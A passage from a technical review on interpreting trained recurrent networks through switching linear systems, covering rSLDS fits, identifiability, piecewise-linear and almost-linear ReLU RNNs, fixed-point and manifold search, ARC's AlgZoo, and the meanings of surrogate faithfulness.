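The slopes fitted to the same network can differ depending on which trials were recorded. For example, $\tanh(2x)$ has a slope of 2 at zero and 0.895 at ±0.479, the boundaries of the middle region. Least squares gives a middle slope of 1.71 if the states are spread evenly between those boundaries, 1.55 if they all lie near the boundaries, and 1.98 if they all lie within ±0.1.

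The fit is less accurate in the outer regime. With states spread evenly from 0.479 to the attractor at 0.9575, the fitted slope is 0.43, while the Jacobian at the attractor is 0.166. The fitted fixed point is at about 1.00. Longer trials move it closer to the attractor because more of the data come from there. But states at the attractor don't constrain the slope, which still depends on the few steps before the network settles. If the trajectory that starts at 0.1 were run for a long time, the fitted slope would be about 0.31.

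A similar result holds in higher dimensions. If the states in a regime have a Gaussian distribution, Stein's lemma makes the regression matrix exactly equal to the average Jacobian over those states. Other distributions weight the Jacobians differently. If the states don't vary in some direction, the data don't determine how the network responds to a perturbation in that direction, and the corresponding fitted entries come from the prior or the regularization. The Jacobian does include this response because it is computed from the update equation.

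For prediction, a line fitted across a region is often better than a tangent at one point. In the middle region, the fitted line's largest one-step error is 0.075, compared with 0.214 for the tangent at zero. Because the network is deterministic, the fitted noise measures how far the network departs from a straight line within the region. In this example, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.031.

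The average can mislead about a particular fixed point. A small displacement from zero grows 32-fold in five steps according to the Jacobian, but only 15-fold according to the fitted slope. An analyst who has the network's weights can use the rSLDS to find regions and their approximate fixed points, then start Sussillo and Barak's search from those points. The Jacobians at the resulting points are exact, and the rSLDS supplies the switching rule, which the Jacobians don't provide.

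### Tests against known fixed points

No published study appears to have fitted an rSLDS to the hidden states of a task-trained network and compared the result with fixed-point linearization of the same network. Smith and colleagues discuss the rSLDS as a relative of the JSLDS, but they compare the accuracy of only the JSLDS and nearest-point linearization. The available evidence comes from systems whose fixed points were known by other means.

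The closest case is a spiking network model of decision-making, in which two groups of neurons compete until one wins. Nassar, Bugallo and colleagues (2018) fitted a tree-structured version of the rSLDS to spikes from some of the neurons, using the method they describe in *Tree-Structured Recurrent Switching Linear Dynamical Systems for Multi-Scale Modeling*. *Metastable dynamics of neural circuits and networks* reproduces their result and reports that the fitted model had two stable fixed points, one for each choice, and a saddle. The fitted dynamics look similar to those of a theoretical reduction of the full network, which was made without data. This is encouraging because the fit recovered the saddle as well as the attractors, but the comparison is visual and the model has only two dimensions.

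Wu and colleagues generated data from a simplified decision model with three linear regimes. In the first regime, evidence accumulates until the two coordinates differ by more than 1. One of the other two regimes then pulls the state to its own attractor. The rSLDS recovered these dynamics from continuous observations and from spikes, and it predicted future states better than a single linear system. This was an easier test than a trained network would be, because the data came from a piecewise-linear system.

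*Modeling Latent Neural Dynamics with Gaussian Process Switching Linear Dynamical Systems* reports a less favourable result for an rSLDS fitted to simulated spikes from 50 neurons. The underlying system had two rotations in opposite directions that blended smoothly into each other. The rSLDS had the correct number of regimes, but it misplaced the boundary between them and located the fixed points less accurately than the paper's own method. The dynamics of a network with tanh units also change smoothly, so an rSLDS fitted to one may make similar errors.

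*JEDI* does the missing experiment with another kind of surrogate, a second recurrent network. It fits the surrogate to activity from a network trained on several tasks, one of which requires remembering a direction and responding later. Earlier work had mapped the trained network's fixed points in each phase of this task. The surrogate reproduced their arrangement, with a central point from which states moved to a ring of points, one for each target. The same activity could be used to test an rSLDS, whose fixed points can be computed from a formula without a further numerical search.

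### What the data can determine

If $x_t$ is hidden, its coordinates are partly arbitrary. For any invertible matrix $T$, replacing $x$ by $Tx$ and the parameters by

$$TA_kT^{-1}, \qquad Tb_k, \qquad CT^{-1}, \qquad RT^{-1}$$

Replacing the latent state $x_t$ with $Tx_t$, for any invertible matrix $T$, gives exactly the same predictions for $h_t$ if $A_k$ becomes $TA_kT^{-1}$, $C$ becomes $CT^{-1}$, and the other parameters, including the noise covariances, change to match. This is why the oval track that Linderman and colleagues recovered was a rotated version of the original. The eigenvalues of $A_k$ stay the same, so conclusions about decay and oscillation don't depend on $T$, but angles and distances between latent states can change. Directions can be compared after mapping them into the network's coordinates, where an eigenvector $v$ of $A_k$ becomes the same $Cv$ for every $T$. Fixing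 $x_t$ in advance, for example as the principal components, removes the freedom to choose $T$.

The regimes are a harder problem, since two models with different boundaries could in principle fit the same data. Balsells-Rodas and colleagues prove conditions under which this cannot happen, for a broad class of models with state-dependent switching and possibly nonlinear regimes. They assume that the data come from a model in this class, with Gaussian noise in every regime, and that the analyst knows the full distribution of the observations, as if there were infinite data.

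| What the data determine | Main further assumptions |
|---|---|
| The continuous state, up to an invertible linear map and a shift | The state and observation noise together map invertibly to the observations; regimes tend to persist; some histories clearly favour each regime; each regime has a coordinate in which no other regime is noisier; at least one regime has an invertible Jacobian somewhere; $K$ is known or the switching probabilities are analytic functions of the state |
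| Each regime's dynamics and the switching rule, up to the regimes' labels | The continuous state is already fixed; regimes persist and some histories separate them; the switching probabilities are analytic |
| The individual coordinates, up to order and scale | The ratios of the regimes' noise levels differ from one coordinate to another |

(An analytic function is one that equals its own Taylor series near every point. The logistic function qualifies, but a hard boundary does not.)

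A trained network meets only some of these conditions. An exact recording of its hidden states has no observation noise. It therefore fits the first result better than Linderman and colleagues' model does, because their model adds noise to every observation. But an ordinary network's dynamics are also noiseless, and the proofs use noise in the dynamics to tell regimes apart. More fundamentally, a tanh network has no true set of linear regimes to recover, so the theorems cannot determine which partition of it is correct. The best partition depends on the trials and on how the analyst measures error.

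Analysts can check a fitted model by refitting it from different random starts and on different halves of the trials. If the boundaries and eigenvalues are similar across fits, the description is at least stable. If they differ but the fits predict equally well, the analyst should not treat any one partition as the network's mechanism.

### Choosing the number of regimes

For a smooth network, the modeler chooses the number of regimes, $K$, according to how detailed the description should be. Smith and colleagues consider the need to tune $K$ a drawback of ordinary switching models, because more regimes make the model more accurate but harder to interpret.

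The one-unit network shows why one-step accuracy is a poor guide. A switching model of this one-bit memory might have two regimes, one for positive states and one for negative states. With states spread evenly between 0 and 0.9575, the regression in the positive half explains 92% of the variance in the next state. But its slope is 0.97 and its fixed point is at about 6, so in a rollout the state drifts far above any value the network can reach. A slope so close to 1 can also be mistaken for slow integration, and errors of this kind can produce false line attractors. With three regimes and boundaries at ±0.479, the rollout settles near 1.00.

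The Gaussian-process paper gives forward-simulation (rollout) accuracy and co-smoothing as two standard scores for choosing $K$ on neural data. In co-smoothing, the model predicts held-out neurons from the rest. Rollouts are the better choice for a trained network, because a model can do well at co-smoothing by using the other units' activity at the same moment, even if it predicts the next state poorly.

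The comparison should include a single linear system ($K = 1$). On recordings from monkeys making perceptual decisions, Wu and colleagues were surprised to find that the rSLDS had no significant advantage over a single linear system, even though linear models fitted to different parts of the trial had qualitatively different dynamics. The JSLDS likewise collapsed to one linear system on recordings from a monkey's motor system. An rSLDS with four regimes would still have divided either dataset into regimes, and the boundaries might have looked meaningful.

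Infinite-state models don't require choosing $K$ in advance. Fox and colleagues' nonparametric prior for the ordinary SLDS allows an unlimited number of regimes, though a finite dataset uses only some of them. Geadah, Pillow and colleagues later developed an infinite version of the rSLDS. These methods suit systems that actually switch. For a smooth network, more data would probably justify dividing the dynamics into ever finer pieces, so the number of regimes would depend partly on the length of the recording.

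### Trees, durations and smooth boundaries

Nassar and colleagues replace the sequence of cuts with a binary tree. The first cut divides the whole space in two, the next cuts divide each half, and each leaf is a regime. This removes the original model's dependence on a single ordering of the regimes. Every node of the tree has its own matrix, and a prior keeps it close to the matrix of the node above:

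$$A_{\text{child}} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(A_{\text{parent}},\ \lambda^{\text{depth}}\,\Sigma\big), \qquad 0 < \lambda < 1$$

Because $\lambda$ is below 1, deeper nodes can differ less from their parents. One fit therefore contains several descriptions of the dynamics, from a single linear system at the root to the full set of regimes at the leaves. An analyst can stop at the level where further detail no longer helps, so the choice of $K$ matters less.

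*Bayesian Inference in Recurrent Explicit Duration Switching Linear Dynamical Systems* (Słupiński and Lipiński, 2024) argues that switching based only on the previous state doesn't capture regular long durations, such as the time a honey bee spends waggling. Its model draws a duration when it enters a regime and counts down to the next switch. Explicit durations are less relevant to a trained network, whose next state depends only on its current state and input. They could help after dimension reduction, if the discarded directions track how long the network has been in a regime.

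Zhang and Saxena replace each linear regime with a small recurrent network. This allows more complex dynamics within a regime, but anyone using the model to interpret a trained network must again analyse nonlinear networks, one for each regime.

The Gaussian-process switching model (gpSLDS) is aimed at the rSLDS's abrupt boundaries. It works in continuous time and blends the linear systems with weights $\pi_j(x)$ that sum to 1:

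$$f(x) = \sum_j \pi_j(x)\,(A_j x + b_j)$$

where $f$ is the velocity of the state. A parameter controls how sharply the weights change from one regime to the next. The method also estimates how uncertain $f$ is at every point, so it can give the probability that a state is a slow point. Typical rSLDS fits give a single estimate of the dynamics without this uncertainty.

Nair, Karigo and colleagues (2023) fitted an rSLDS to recordings from the mouse hypothalamus and reported an approximate line attractor in *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state*. A gpSLDS later fitted to 104 neurons from one mouse gave a high probability of slow points in the same region. The two models forecast the recording about equally well up to 500 steps ahead, and the gpSLDS did better beyond that.

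Smooth boundaries have a cost for interpretation. Differentiating $f$ gives

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x} = \sum_j \pi_j A_j + \sum_j (A_j x + b_j)\,(\nabla \pi_j)^\top$$

The second sum is large where the weights change quickly, so near a boundary the local dynamics differ from those of every $A_j$. The JSLDS's Jacobian $J$ similarly differs from its true derivative. The gpSLDS is also hard to fit with more than three latent dimensions, because its memory use grows exponentially with their number. Three dimensions may be enough for three-bit memory, where the standard solution is close to a cube, but not for networks that use many more.

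## Networks that are switching linear systems by construction

A recurrent network of rectified linear units (ReLUs) is already a switching linear system. A ReLU returns its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise, so it is linear on each side of zero. Anyone who has the network's weights can write down its regimes exactly. A switching model of a smooth network is always an approximation, because a smooth network has no linear regions.

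### From signs to linear rules

One common form, the piecewise-linear RNN, has the update

$$h_t = A h_{t-1} + W\phi(h_{t-1}) + B u_t + b$$

where $A$ is a diagonal matrix and $\phi$ applies the ReLU to each entry of the state. Let $D$ be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for every positive entry of $h_{t-1}$ and a 0 for every other entry. Then $\phi(h_{t-1}) = D h_{t-1}$, and the update becomes

$$h_t = (A + WD)\,h_{t-1} + B u_t + b$$

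The signs of the state's entries determine $D$, and so which affine rule the network follows. Until an entry changes sign, $D$ stays the same and the network follows one affine rule with Jacobian $J_D = A + WD$. The diagonal of $D$, written as a string of zeros and ones, is the region code.

Many ReLU networks instead apply the ReLU last, as in $h_t = \phi(Wh_{t-1} + Bu_t + b)$. If $v_t$ is the quantity inside the brackets, then $v_t = W\phi(v_{t-1}) + Bu_t + b$, which is the same form with $A = 0$.

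When unit $i$ changes sign, only column $i$ of $J_D$ changes, and that column multiplies an entry that is zero at the boundary. The rules on either side of the boundary therefore agree there, so the network has none of the nearest-point surrogate's jumps. Inside each region, $J_D$ is also the network's true derivative, without the extra terms of the JSLDS.

For a constant input $u^*$, each region has a candidate fixed point:

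$$h^*_D = (I - J_D)^{-1}(b + Bu^*)$$

Solving this equation replaces the numerical search and requires no tolerance. As in a fitted rSLDS, the candidate is a fixed point of the network only if it lies in its own region, meaning its signs match $D$. Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues (2023), in *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training*, call a candidate that fails this check virtual. If $J_D$ has an eigenvalue of exactly 1, the inverse doesn't exist, and the rule has either no fixed point or a continuous set of them, such as a piece of a line attractor.

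### Two units, four regions

Suppose two units inhibit each other whenever they are positive:

$$x_t = 0.8x_{t-1} - 0.4\phi(y_{t-1}) + 0.6, \qquad y_t = 0.8y_{t-1} - 0.4\phi(x_{t-1}) + 0.6$$

| Region code | Rows of the Jacobian | Eigenvalues | Candidate fixed point | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | (0.8, −0.4), (−0.4, 0.8) | 1.2 and 0.4 | (1, 1) | Saddle |
| 10 | (0.8, 0), (−0.4, 0.8) | 0.8 twice | (3, −3) | Attractor |
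| 01 | (0.8, −0.4), (0, 0.8) | 0.8 twice | (−3, 3) | Attractor |
| 00 | (0.8, 0), (0, 0.8) | 0.8 twice | (3, 3) | Virtual, since it lies in region 11 |

This network is a one-bit memory, like $\tanh(2x)$, and the table describes it completely. When the state starts at (0.5, 0.4), the difference between the units grows by 20% per step. At step 17 the second unit turns negative, which changes the code from 11 to 10, and the state then settles at (3, −3). The difference never changes sign, so the line $x = y$ separates the two basins of attraction.

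### The number of regions

A network with $n$ ReLU units can have up to $2^n$ regions, which is four for two units, over a million for 20, and about $3 \times 10^{38}$ for 128. A search for a cycle of $k$ steps may have to check up to $2^{nk}$ combinations of regions.

Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues avoid most of this work with an algorithm called SCYFI (Searcher for Cycles and Fixed Points). It picks a region at random and solves for the candidate. If the candidate is virtual, SCYFI moves to the region where the candidate lies and solves again. After a set number of failures, it restarts from a new random region. In the two-unit network, a search that begins in region 00 finds the virtual point (3, 3), moves to region 11 and finds the saddle there.

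In tests on networks with one known fixed point, the number of regions SCYFI had to search grew polynomially or more slowly with the number of units, for reasonable choices of eigenvalues. Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues prove that the search takes at most linear time, but only under conditions that include $\lVert A\rVert + \lVert W\rVert < 1$. Under that condition, every step brings any two states closer together, so the network has a single fixed point, and running the network would be enough to find it. For a network with several memories, SCYFI is a heuristic that seems to work well. Each point it returns is exact, but the list may be incomplete.

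A complete list of fixed points is possible when the recurrent weight matrix has low rank. *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (Pals, Sağtekin and colleagues, 2024) uses the fact that the dynamics of a rank-$R$ network stay in an $R$-dimensional subspace, which crosses only some of the regions. With rank 2 and 128 units, each unit's boundary cuts a plane along a line, and 128 lines divide a plane into at most 8,257 pieces, few enough for a computer to check them all. For a fixed rank, the number of linear systems to solve grows polynomially with the number of units.

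### Almost-linear networks

Another way to limit the number of regions is to use fewer ReLUs. Brenner, Hemmer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Almost-Linear RNNs Yield Highly Interpretable Symbolic Codes in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* that piecewise-linear networks often need at least as many units as there are observed variables, so their regions soon become too numerous to analyse. In their almost-linear RNN, only $P$ of the $M$ units have a ReLU, and the rest are linear. The number of possible regions is therefore $2^P$ however large $M$ is, so a network with 20 units and two ReLUs has four possible regions.

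Brenner and colleagues used these networks to learn dynamical systems from time series, aiming for a model that reproduces the original system's long-term behaviour when it runs on its own. They tested the method on two chaotic systems for which researchers had already built minimal piecewise-linear versions by hand.

| System | ReLU units | Regions | How the regions produce the motion |
|---|---|---|---|
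| Rössler | 1 | 2 | The state spirals outwards in one region, enters the other, makes about half a turn and returns |
| Lorenz | 2 | 3 | The state spirals outwards in either of two lobes, and a region with a saddle between them sends it to one lobe or the other |

Both results closely matched the hand-built versions. The rSLDS that Linderman and colleagues fitted to the Lorenz system had only two regimes, but its rules did not have to agree at the boundary between them. The almost-linear network may have used a third regime because it had to be continuous.

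The regions were also reproducible. Across 20 training runs, the graph of permitted transitions between them was identical, and the fixed points and largest eigenvalues were nearly the same. In standard piecewise-linear networks, the assignment of regions varied strongly from run to run.

These small networks reproduce the overall structure of the attractors but not their full geometry or timing. For the Rössler system, Brenner and colleagues obtained an almost perfect geometric match with ten ReLUs. Most of the additional regions covered the part of the attractor where the system's one nonlinear term matters. Ten ReLUs allow 1,024 regions, but a trained network visited only 45, and four of those covered 80% of the data. Tamura and Tanaka therefore count visited regions rather than ReLUs when they look for the smallest network of this kind.

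Results on human data were more mixed. Three regions were enough to model an electrocardiogram, and one of them corresponded to the Q wave, which begins the electrical activation of the heart's ventricles. The network's trajectories separated at a rate of 1.96 per second, compared with 2.19 for the recording. On brain scans, the four regions of a network with two ReLUs often lined up with the stages of the subjects' tasks. However, Brenner and colleagues had to reset part of this network's state to match the data every seven steps, so it did not produce long rollouts.

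They also prove that region codes preserve some basic facts about the dynamics. A trajectory converges to a fixed point exactly when its sequence of codes eventually stops changing. It converges to a cycle exactly when the codes eventually repeat periodically, and it is irregular exactly when they never do. The theorems hold if the network doesn't diverge and no region's Jacobian has an eigenvalue of modulus 1.

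That second assumption rules out perfect line attractors, as the Hartman-Grobman theorem does. Brenner and colleagues reply that a trained network almost never has an eigenvalue of exactly 1. This is true but doesn't help much in a short trial. With an eigenvalue of 0.999, the state can store a running total by moving along a line for hundreds of steps without leaving its region. The code then stays constant while the total changes.

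Later work keeps the same basic design. *Continuous-Time Piecewise-Linear Recurrent Neural Networks* (Brändle, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) extends it to continuous time. *Teacher Forcing as Generalized Bayes* (2026) treats the region code of an almost-linear network as the discrete state of a switching surrogate and examines a mismatch that arises when training on chaotic systems.

### How much nonlinearity a task needs

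The number of ReLUs can also be an experimental variable. In *Uncovering the Computational Roles of Nonlinearity in Sequence Modeling Using Almost-Linear RNNs*, Brenner and Koppe (2026) trained almost-linear networks on a range of tasks and varied $P$ from zero to the full number of units. The networks' outputs were linear functions of the hidden state, so most of the computation had to happen in the recurrent part.

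| Task | With no ReLU units | With ReLU units |
|---|---|---|
| Judging film reviews | Already as accurate as with 100 ReLUs | No significant gain |
| Recognising digits read pixel by pixel | Slightly less accurate | Best at intermediate $P$ |
| Copying eight symbols after a 200-step delay | Above chance but never highly accurate | Often perfect with one, worse with more |
| Adding two marked numbers | Impossible | Error falls by orders of magnitude with one |
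| Context-dependent integration | Chance | Near-perfect with one |
| Eleven cognitive tasks in one network | Two tasks solved | One ReLU helps on nearly all |
| Translating commands into actions (SCAN) | 20–30% of sequences correct | Over 99.9% with 32 in each half of the network, about 96% with all 128 |

The film-review result agrees with the line attractor that Maheswaranathan and colleagues found. One slow mode with an eigenvalue near 1 accounts for 98% of the variance, and strongly positive or negative words push the state along it. The networks received pretrained word vectors in which "good" and "bad" already differ, which made the task easier for the recurrent part. The finding that no nonlinearity is needed therefore applies only to adding up the evidence, not to reading English in general.

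In the addition task, the network receives a stream of numbers $x_t$ and a mask $m_t$ that equals 1 at two time points and 0 elsewhere. It must output the sum of the two marked numbers. The final output of a linear network has the form

$$\sum_t (\alpha_t x_t + \beta_t m_t) + c$$

Raising $x_t$ by 0.1 changes this output by $0.1\alpha_t$ whether or not the mask marks $x_t$. No choice of weights can fix that, because the task requires the product $m_t x_t$. If the numbers lie between 0 and 1, one ReLU is enough:

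$$g_t = x_t + m_t - 1, \qquad s_t = s_{t-1} + \phi(g_{t-1})$$

The gate $g$ is positive only at marked steps, where it equals $x_t$, and $s$ sums the values that pass through the gate. The gate's region bit is therefore 1 at marked steps and 0 otherwise.

Brenner and Koppe found that a trained network with two ReLUs used its regions in a similar way, staying in one for nearly the whole sequence and entering another only at the marked steps. Unlike the hand-built gate, the trained network's state also drifted steadily, and each marked number shifted it to a parallel path that would reach the correct total after 100 steps. A longer sequence would presumably make it overshoot. The codes alone would not reveal the drift, because it happens within a region.

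The copy task shows even more clearly that a region code omits information the network uses. Eight symbols drawn from four kinds can form 65,536 sequences, but a network with one ReLU has only two regions, one for the input and recall phases and the other for the delay. The linear dynamics hold the memory of the sequence. The sequence determines where the state enters a long, complicated transient in the delay region, and the network later recovers the symbols from the point where the state leaves.

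In context-dependent integration, a cue tells the network which rule to apply to the stimuli that follow. Each rule has its own region with its own slow mode. The input matrix $B$ is the same in every region, so a stimulus has the same immediate effect on the state under either rule. The regions can differ only in how $J_D$ then transforms that effect, for example whether it feeds the slow mode or fades. The selection vector has the same function in vanilla networks. Brenner and Koppe also trained a network both to perform a similar task and to reproduce recordings from the auditory cortex of rats doing it. Again, adding one ReLU raised accuracy from chance to near-perfect.

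In the experiment with eleven tasks, the best $P$ depended on the amount of data. With 20 training samples per task, networks with one to eight ReLUs beat both linear and fully nonlinear ones. With 50 samples, networks with four to 16 ReLUs performed best, and with 500, fully nonlinear networks did. Networks with few ReLUs reused regions across tasks. At $P = 4$, tasks that require responding towards a stimulus had similar distributions of region codes, and tasks that require the opposite response formed a second group. At $P = 64$, each task had its own codes and the grouping disappeared.

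Brenner and Koppe attribute the poorer results at high $P$ partly to unstable training, so these results do not show that extra nonlinearity is inherently harmful. Some fully nonlinear networks did better on the addition task than sparsely nonlinear ones, while others broke the running sum into many regions. Many of their units had shifted so far from zero that they rarely changed sign and were linear in practice.

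The gating and routing mechanisms were inferred by comparing region codes with events in the task. Intervening on the network would be a stronger test. For example, an experimenter could hold the gate's bit at 0 when a marked number arrives and check whether the network leaves out only that number.

### Cycles, basins and chaos

The exact linear rules also make it possible to find cycles, by extending the fixed-point equation so that the product of the Jacobians along the cycle replaces $J_D$. Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues trained a network with 20 ReLUs on recordings from a spiking neuron and found a stable cycle of 39 steps that corresponds to the spikes. By repeating the search during training, they traced a sudden jump in the loss to a fixed point or cycle diverging to infinity as an eigenvalue approached 1. This can happen because the formula for $h^*_D$ contains $(I - J_D)^{-1}$,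 which grows without limit there.

Fixed points and cycles show where a network can settle, but not which starting states lead to each one. The boundary between two basins of attraction is usually the stable manifold of a saddle, the set of all states that converge to the saddle. Sussillo and Barak could only probe such boundaries one pulse at a time. *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs* (Eisenmann, Brändle et al., 2025) constructs them from the network's weights.

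Their algorithm first finds a saddle with SCYFI. In the saddle's region, the stable manifold is a flat piece spanned by the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues have modulus below 1. The algorithm samples points on this piece and runs the network backwards from them until they enter neighbouring regions. There it fits a new piece through the points, and this piece may be curved if the region's dynamics rotate. It repeats this from region to region. Running the network forwards instead gives the unstable manifold, the set of states that lead away from the saddle.

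A boundary can bend in the two-unit network. If the first unit's constant falls from 0.6 to 0.54, the saddle moves to (1.1, 0.8), and its stable manifold in region 11 becomes the line $x - y = 0.3$, which reaches the edge of the region at (0.3, 0). The states in region 10 that the network maps onto this line satisfy $1.2x - 0.8y = 0.36$, so the boundary continues at a different angle to (0, −0.45), where it enters region 00 and bends again.

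Stepping backwards requires every state to have exactly one predecessor. This holds if the Jacobians of neighbouring regions have determinants of the same sign, as they do in the two-unit network (0.48 in region 11 and 0.64 elsewhere). Eisenmann, Brändle and colleagues penalise negative determinants during training to encourage this. Applying the penalty to 1% of the regions, chosen from those that trajectories cross, made almost the whole network invertible and hardly affected its accuracy.

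They justify the penalty on the grounds that most physical systems they want to model are invertible. This argument is weaker for a network trained on a task, because the task may require it to discard information. Networks with $A = 0$ cannot meet the condition, because whenever a unit is inactive, $J_D = WD$ has a column of zeros and the network erases that unit's value. The method therefore does not apply to vanilla ReLU networks.

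The main tests covered four systems. The quality score, whose best value is 1, measures both whether states on the computed manifold approach the saddle and whether states elsewhere stay further away.

| System | Network | Quality score | What the manifold separates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duffing oscillator | 2 state variables, 10 ReLUs | 0.97 | Two spiral attractors |
| Two-choice decision task | 15 units, 6 of them ReLUs | 0.95 | The two choices |
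| Lorenz system | 3 state variables, 20 ReLUs | 0.78 | No pair of basins, but the shape matches the original equations |
| Recording from a cortical neuron | 25 units, 6 of them ReLUs | 0.76 | Rest and regular spiking |

In the decision network, the two attractors lie 0.34 and 0.32 from the boundary, so reversing either choice takes a disturbance of about the same size. In the neuron model, the resting state is 1.2 from the boundary and the spiking cycle is 2.3 away at its lowest point, so rest is the more fragile state. These distances depend on each network's behaviour far from the attractors, so they could not have been found from a list of fixed points and eigenvalues.

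The manifolds can also show that a network is chaotic. If a saddle's stable and unstable manifolds cross somewhere other than at the saddle, a standard theorem implies that the network is chaotic. Eisenmann, Brändle and colleagues found a crossing between the manifolds of two different saddles in a network trained on electrocardiograms, which also implies chaos. But chaos limits the construction, since the manifolds may fold into fractals that no finite set of flat or curved pieces can describe. The method also misses any boundary whose saddle SCYFI has not found.

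### A hard test: AlgZoo

Exact linear regions are not enough to make even small ReLU networks easy to understand. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to explain the behaviour of neural networks, tested this with *AlgZoo* (2026), a collection of models with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. ARC has spent the most effort on ReLU recurrent networks that take a sequence of numbers and output the position of the second largest.

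| Hidden units | Numbers in the sequence | Parameters | Accuracy | Understood? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | About 99.99% | Yes |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | No |

Under ARC's standard, an explanation must let us estimate a model's accuracy from its weights, without running the model on sample inputs. For practical purposes, the estimate should be at least as accurate as sampling with the same amount of computation. For full understanding, the explanation should also rely on no more bits of unexplained surprising information than the number of bits of optimization that went into selecting the model.

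The smallest network meets this standard through a region-by-region analysis. The difference between its two outputs is a piecewise-linear function of the two inputs, with six pieces:

$$\Delta(x_0, x_1) = a_0x_0 - a_1x_1$$

In four of the pieces, the larger coefficient ensures the right answer. In the other two, $a_0$ and $a_1$ are equal to within about one part in 2,048, so the network errs only in a thin wedge next to the line $x_0 = x_1$. The wedge's width implies an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, close to the measured rate. The explanation comes to about 40 bits, which ARC considers plausible for the amount of optimization involved.

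For the 32-parameter network, checking every piece was already too crude, and ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the work. For the 432-parameter network, checking every piece is infeasible. A single step has at most 65,536 regions, and a computer could list all their Jacobians in moments, but the answer depends on ten consecutive steps. With 16 units, that allows up to $2^{160}$ sequences of region codes. Many of these can't occur, but the number of linear pieces still grows exponentially with the length of the sequence.

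Fixed points help little here. The AlgZoo networks have no constant term, so with zero input the candidate fixed point is the origin in every region where $I - J_D$ is invertible. The only other possibilities are continuous sets of fixed points, and the part of the 432-parameter network that ARC could explain contains one. To a good approximation, two of its units follow

$$p_t = \phi(p_{t-1} + q_{t-1}), \qquad q_t = \phi(x_t - p_{t-1} - q_{t-1})$$

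For the inputs 0.3, 0.9 and 0.5, $q$ takes the values 0.3, 0.6 and 0, while $p$ takes the values 0, 0.3 and 0.9. The sum $p + q$ is the largest positive input so far, and $q$ is positive only when a new input exceeds all the earlier ones. With zero input, every state with $p \geq 0$ and $q = 0$ is a fixed point, so the network stores the running maximum on half of a line attractor.

Three more units compute related quantities, such as the maximum of all the numbers except one. When the number left out is the largest, the maximum of the rest is the second largest. ARC used this idea to build a 22-unit network by hand that is 99% accurate. However, most of the trained network's other 11 units have dense connections, and ARC could not match them to units in the hand-built version. The approximation errors also matter more as the units become more complex. ARC has no estimate of the trained network's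 accuracy that can compete with sampling, and says finding one would be a major research breakthrough.

The two equations for $p$ and $q$ are a good answer for an analyst who only wants to know how the network stores the maximum, so one could object that ARC asks for too much. But that answer came from finding a small group of units that hardly depends on the rest, and a list of regions would not have revealed that group.

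### An exact description or another surrogate

A piecewise-linear description is exact only for the network whose weights define the regions. In an existing ReLU network, such as those in AlgZoo, the regions and Jacobians are properties of the network itself, so errors can enter only when the analyst simplifies them, for example by ignoring weak connections.

An almost-linear network trained in place of a tanh or gated network is also a surrogate for the original. If it is trained only on the task, its hidden states need not correspond to those of the original, and the two networks may solve the task differently, as Smith and colleagues' standard and co-trained GRUs did. If it is instead trained to reproduce the original's recorded hidden states, it serves the same purpose as a fitted rSLDS, with the advantage that its dynamics are continuous across boundaries, and it should be tested on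 held-out rollouts in the same way.

Brenner and Koppe accept that different nonlinearities can carry out a computation in different ways. They expect only the functional roles to carry over, such as a slow linear memory with occasional nonlinear events that gate or redirect it. Some evidence for this is that networks with tanh and other activation functions also improved sharply on the addition task when one unit became nonlinear. But the tanh networks had roughly ten times the squared error, and their mechanism did not separate as cleanly into regions. An analyst who finds a gate in an almost-linear network therefore still needs to test whether the GRU has one.

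An engineer who is free to choose the architecture can avoid this problem by using the almost-linear network itself. This would not lower accuracy on most of Brenner and Koppe's single tasks, but it would lower accuracy somewhat in their eleven-task experiment once data were plentiful.

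## What it means for a surrogate to be faithful

An analyst who has to explain an existing network cannot choose its architecture, and so needs to know whether a surrogate is faithful to it. The word "faithful" can stand for six different claims:

- The surrogate's one-step predictions are close to the network's next states.
- Its rollouts stay close to the network's trajectories for a whole trial.
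- It produces the same outputs on the task.
- It has the same fixed points, with the same stability and the same basins of attraction.
- It responds as the network does when a disturbance moves the state away from the trajectories used for fitting.
- It describes the network that the analyst set out to explain, and not a modified version of it.

### How the claims come apart

The linearized LSTM of Maheswaranathan and colleagues had one-step errors of only about 10%, but its rollouts diverged. Even accurate rollouts do not guarantee that a surrogate has the right fixed points. Suppose a network multiplies a stored value by 0.999 at every step and its surrogate leaves the value unchanged. The two differ by only 2.5% after 25 steps, but the network has a single fixed point at zero, while every value is a fixed point of the surrogate.

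Conversely, the nearest-point surrogate of $x_t = \tanh(2x_{t-1})$ has exactly the right fixed points, slopes and basins but can still give the wrong output. It runs about a step early, so a badly timed pulse can leave it storing the opposite bit from the network. In a larger network, the output may depend on only a few directions of the state, so a surrogate can produce every output correctly without matching anything else the network does.

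Zang, Hao and Cai (2026), in *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley*, measured gaps of this kind in a system with known equations. The Hodgkin-Huxley model describes a nerve cell's voltage using three hidden variables, called gates, that control the flow of ions. They trained models on simulated current and voltage alone, then fitted a simple map from each model's latent state and the voltage to the gates. With three latent dimensions, the map explained 99.5% of the variance in the gates on familiar kinds of stimulation, but its $R^2$ (1 is perfect) fell to 0.378 on new kinds. Using six dimensions raised the $R^2$ on new kinds to 0.841, although prediction on familiar stimulation improved only gradually beyond three dimensions.

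Even accurate states did not guarantee accurate dynamics. When the simulated experiment held the voltage at set values, the map recovered the fastest gate with an $R^2$ above 0.99, but the gate's rate of change disagreed with the true equation. The same check gave good agreement for coordinates that were known to be correct, so the check itself was not at fault. In the true model, a gate $x$ relaxes towards a target with time constant $\tau$. If $f(x)$ is its true velocity and $\hat x$ the estimate, the error in the velocity splits exactly into two parts:

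$$\dot{\hat x} - f(x) = \big[\dot{\hat x} - f(\hat x)\big] - \frac{\hat x - x}{\tau}$$

A state error of 0.01 contributes 0.002 per millisecond to the last term if $\tau$ is 5 ms, but 0.1 per millisecond if $\tau$ is 0.1 ms. The two parts can also cancel or reinforce each other, so surrogates with similar state errors can have very different errors in their dynamics.

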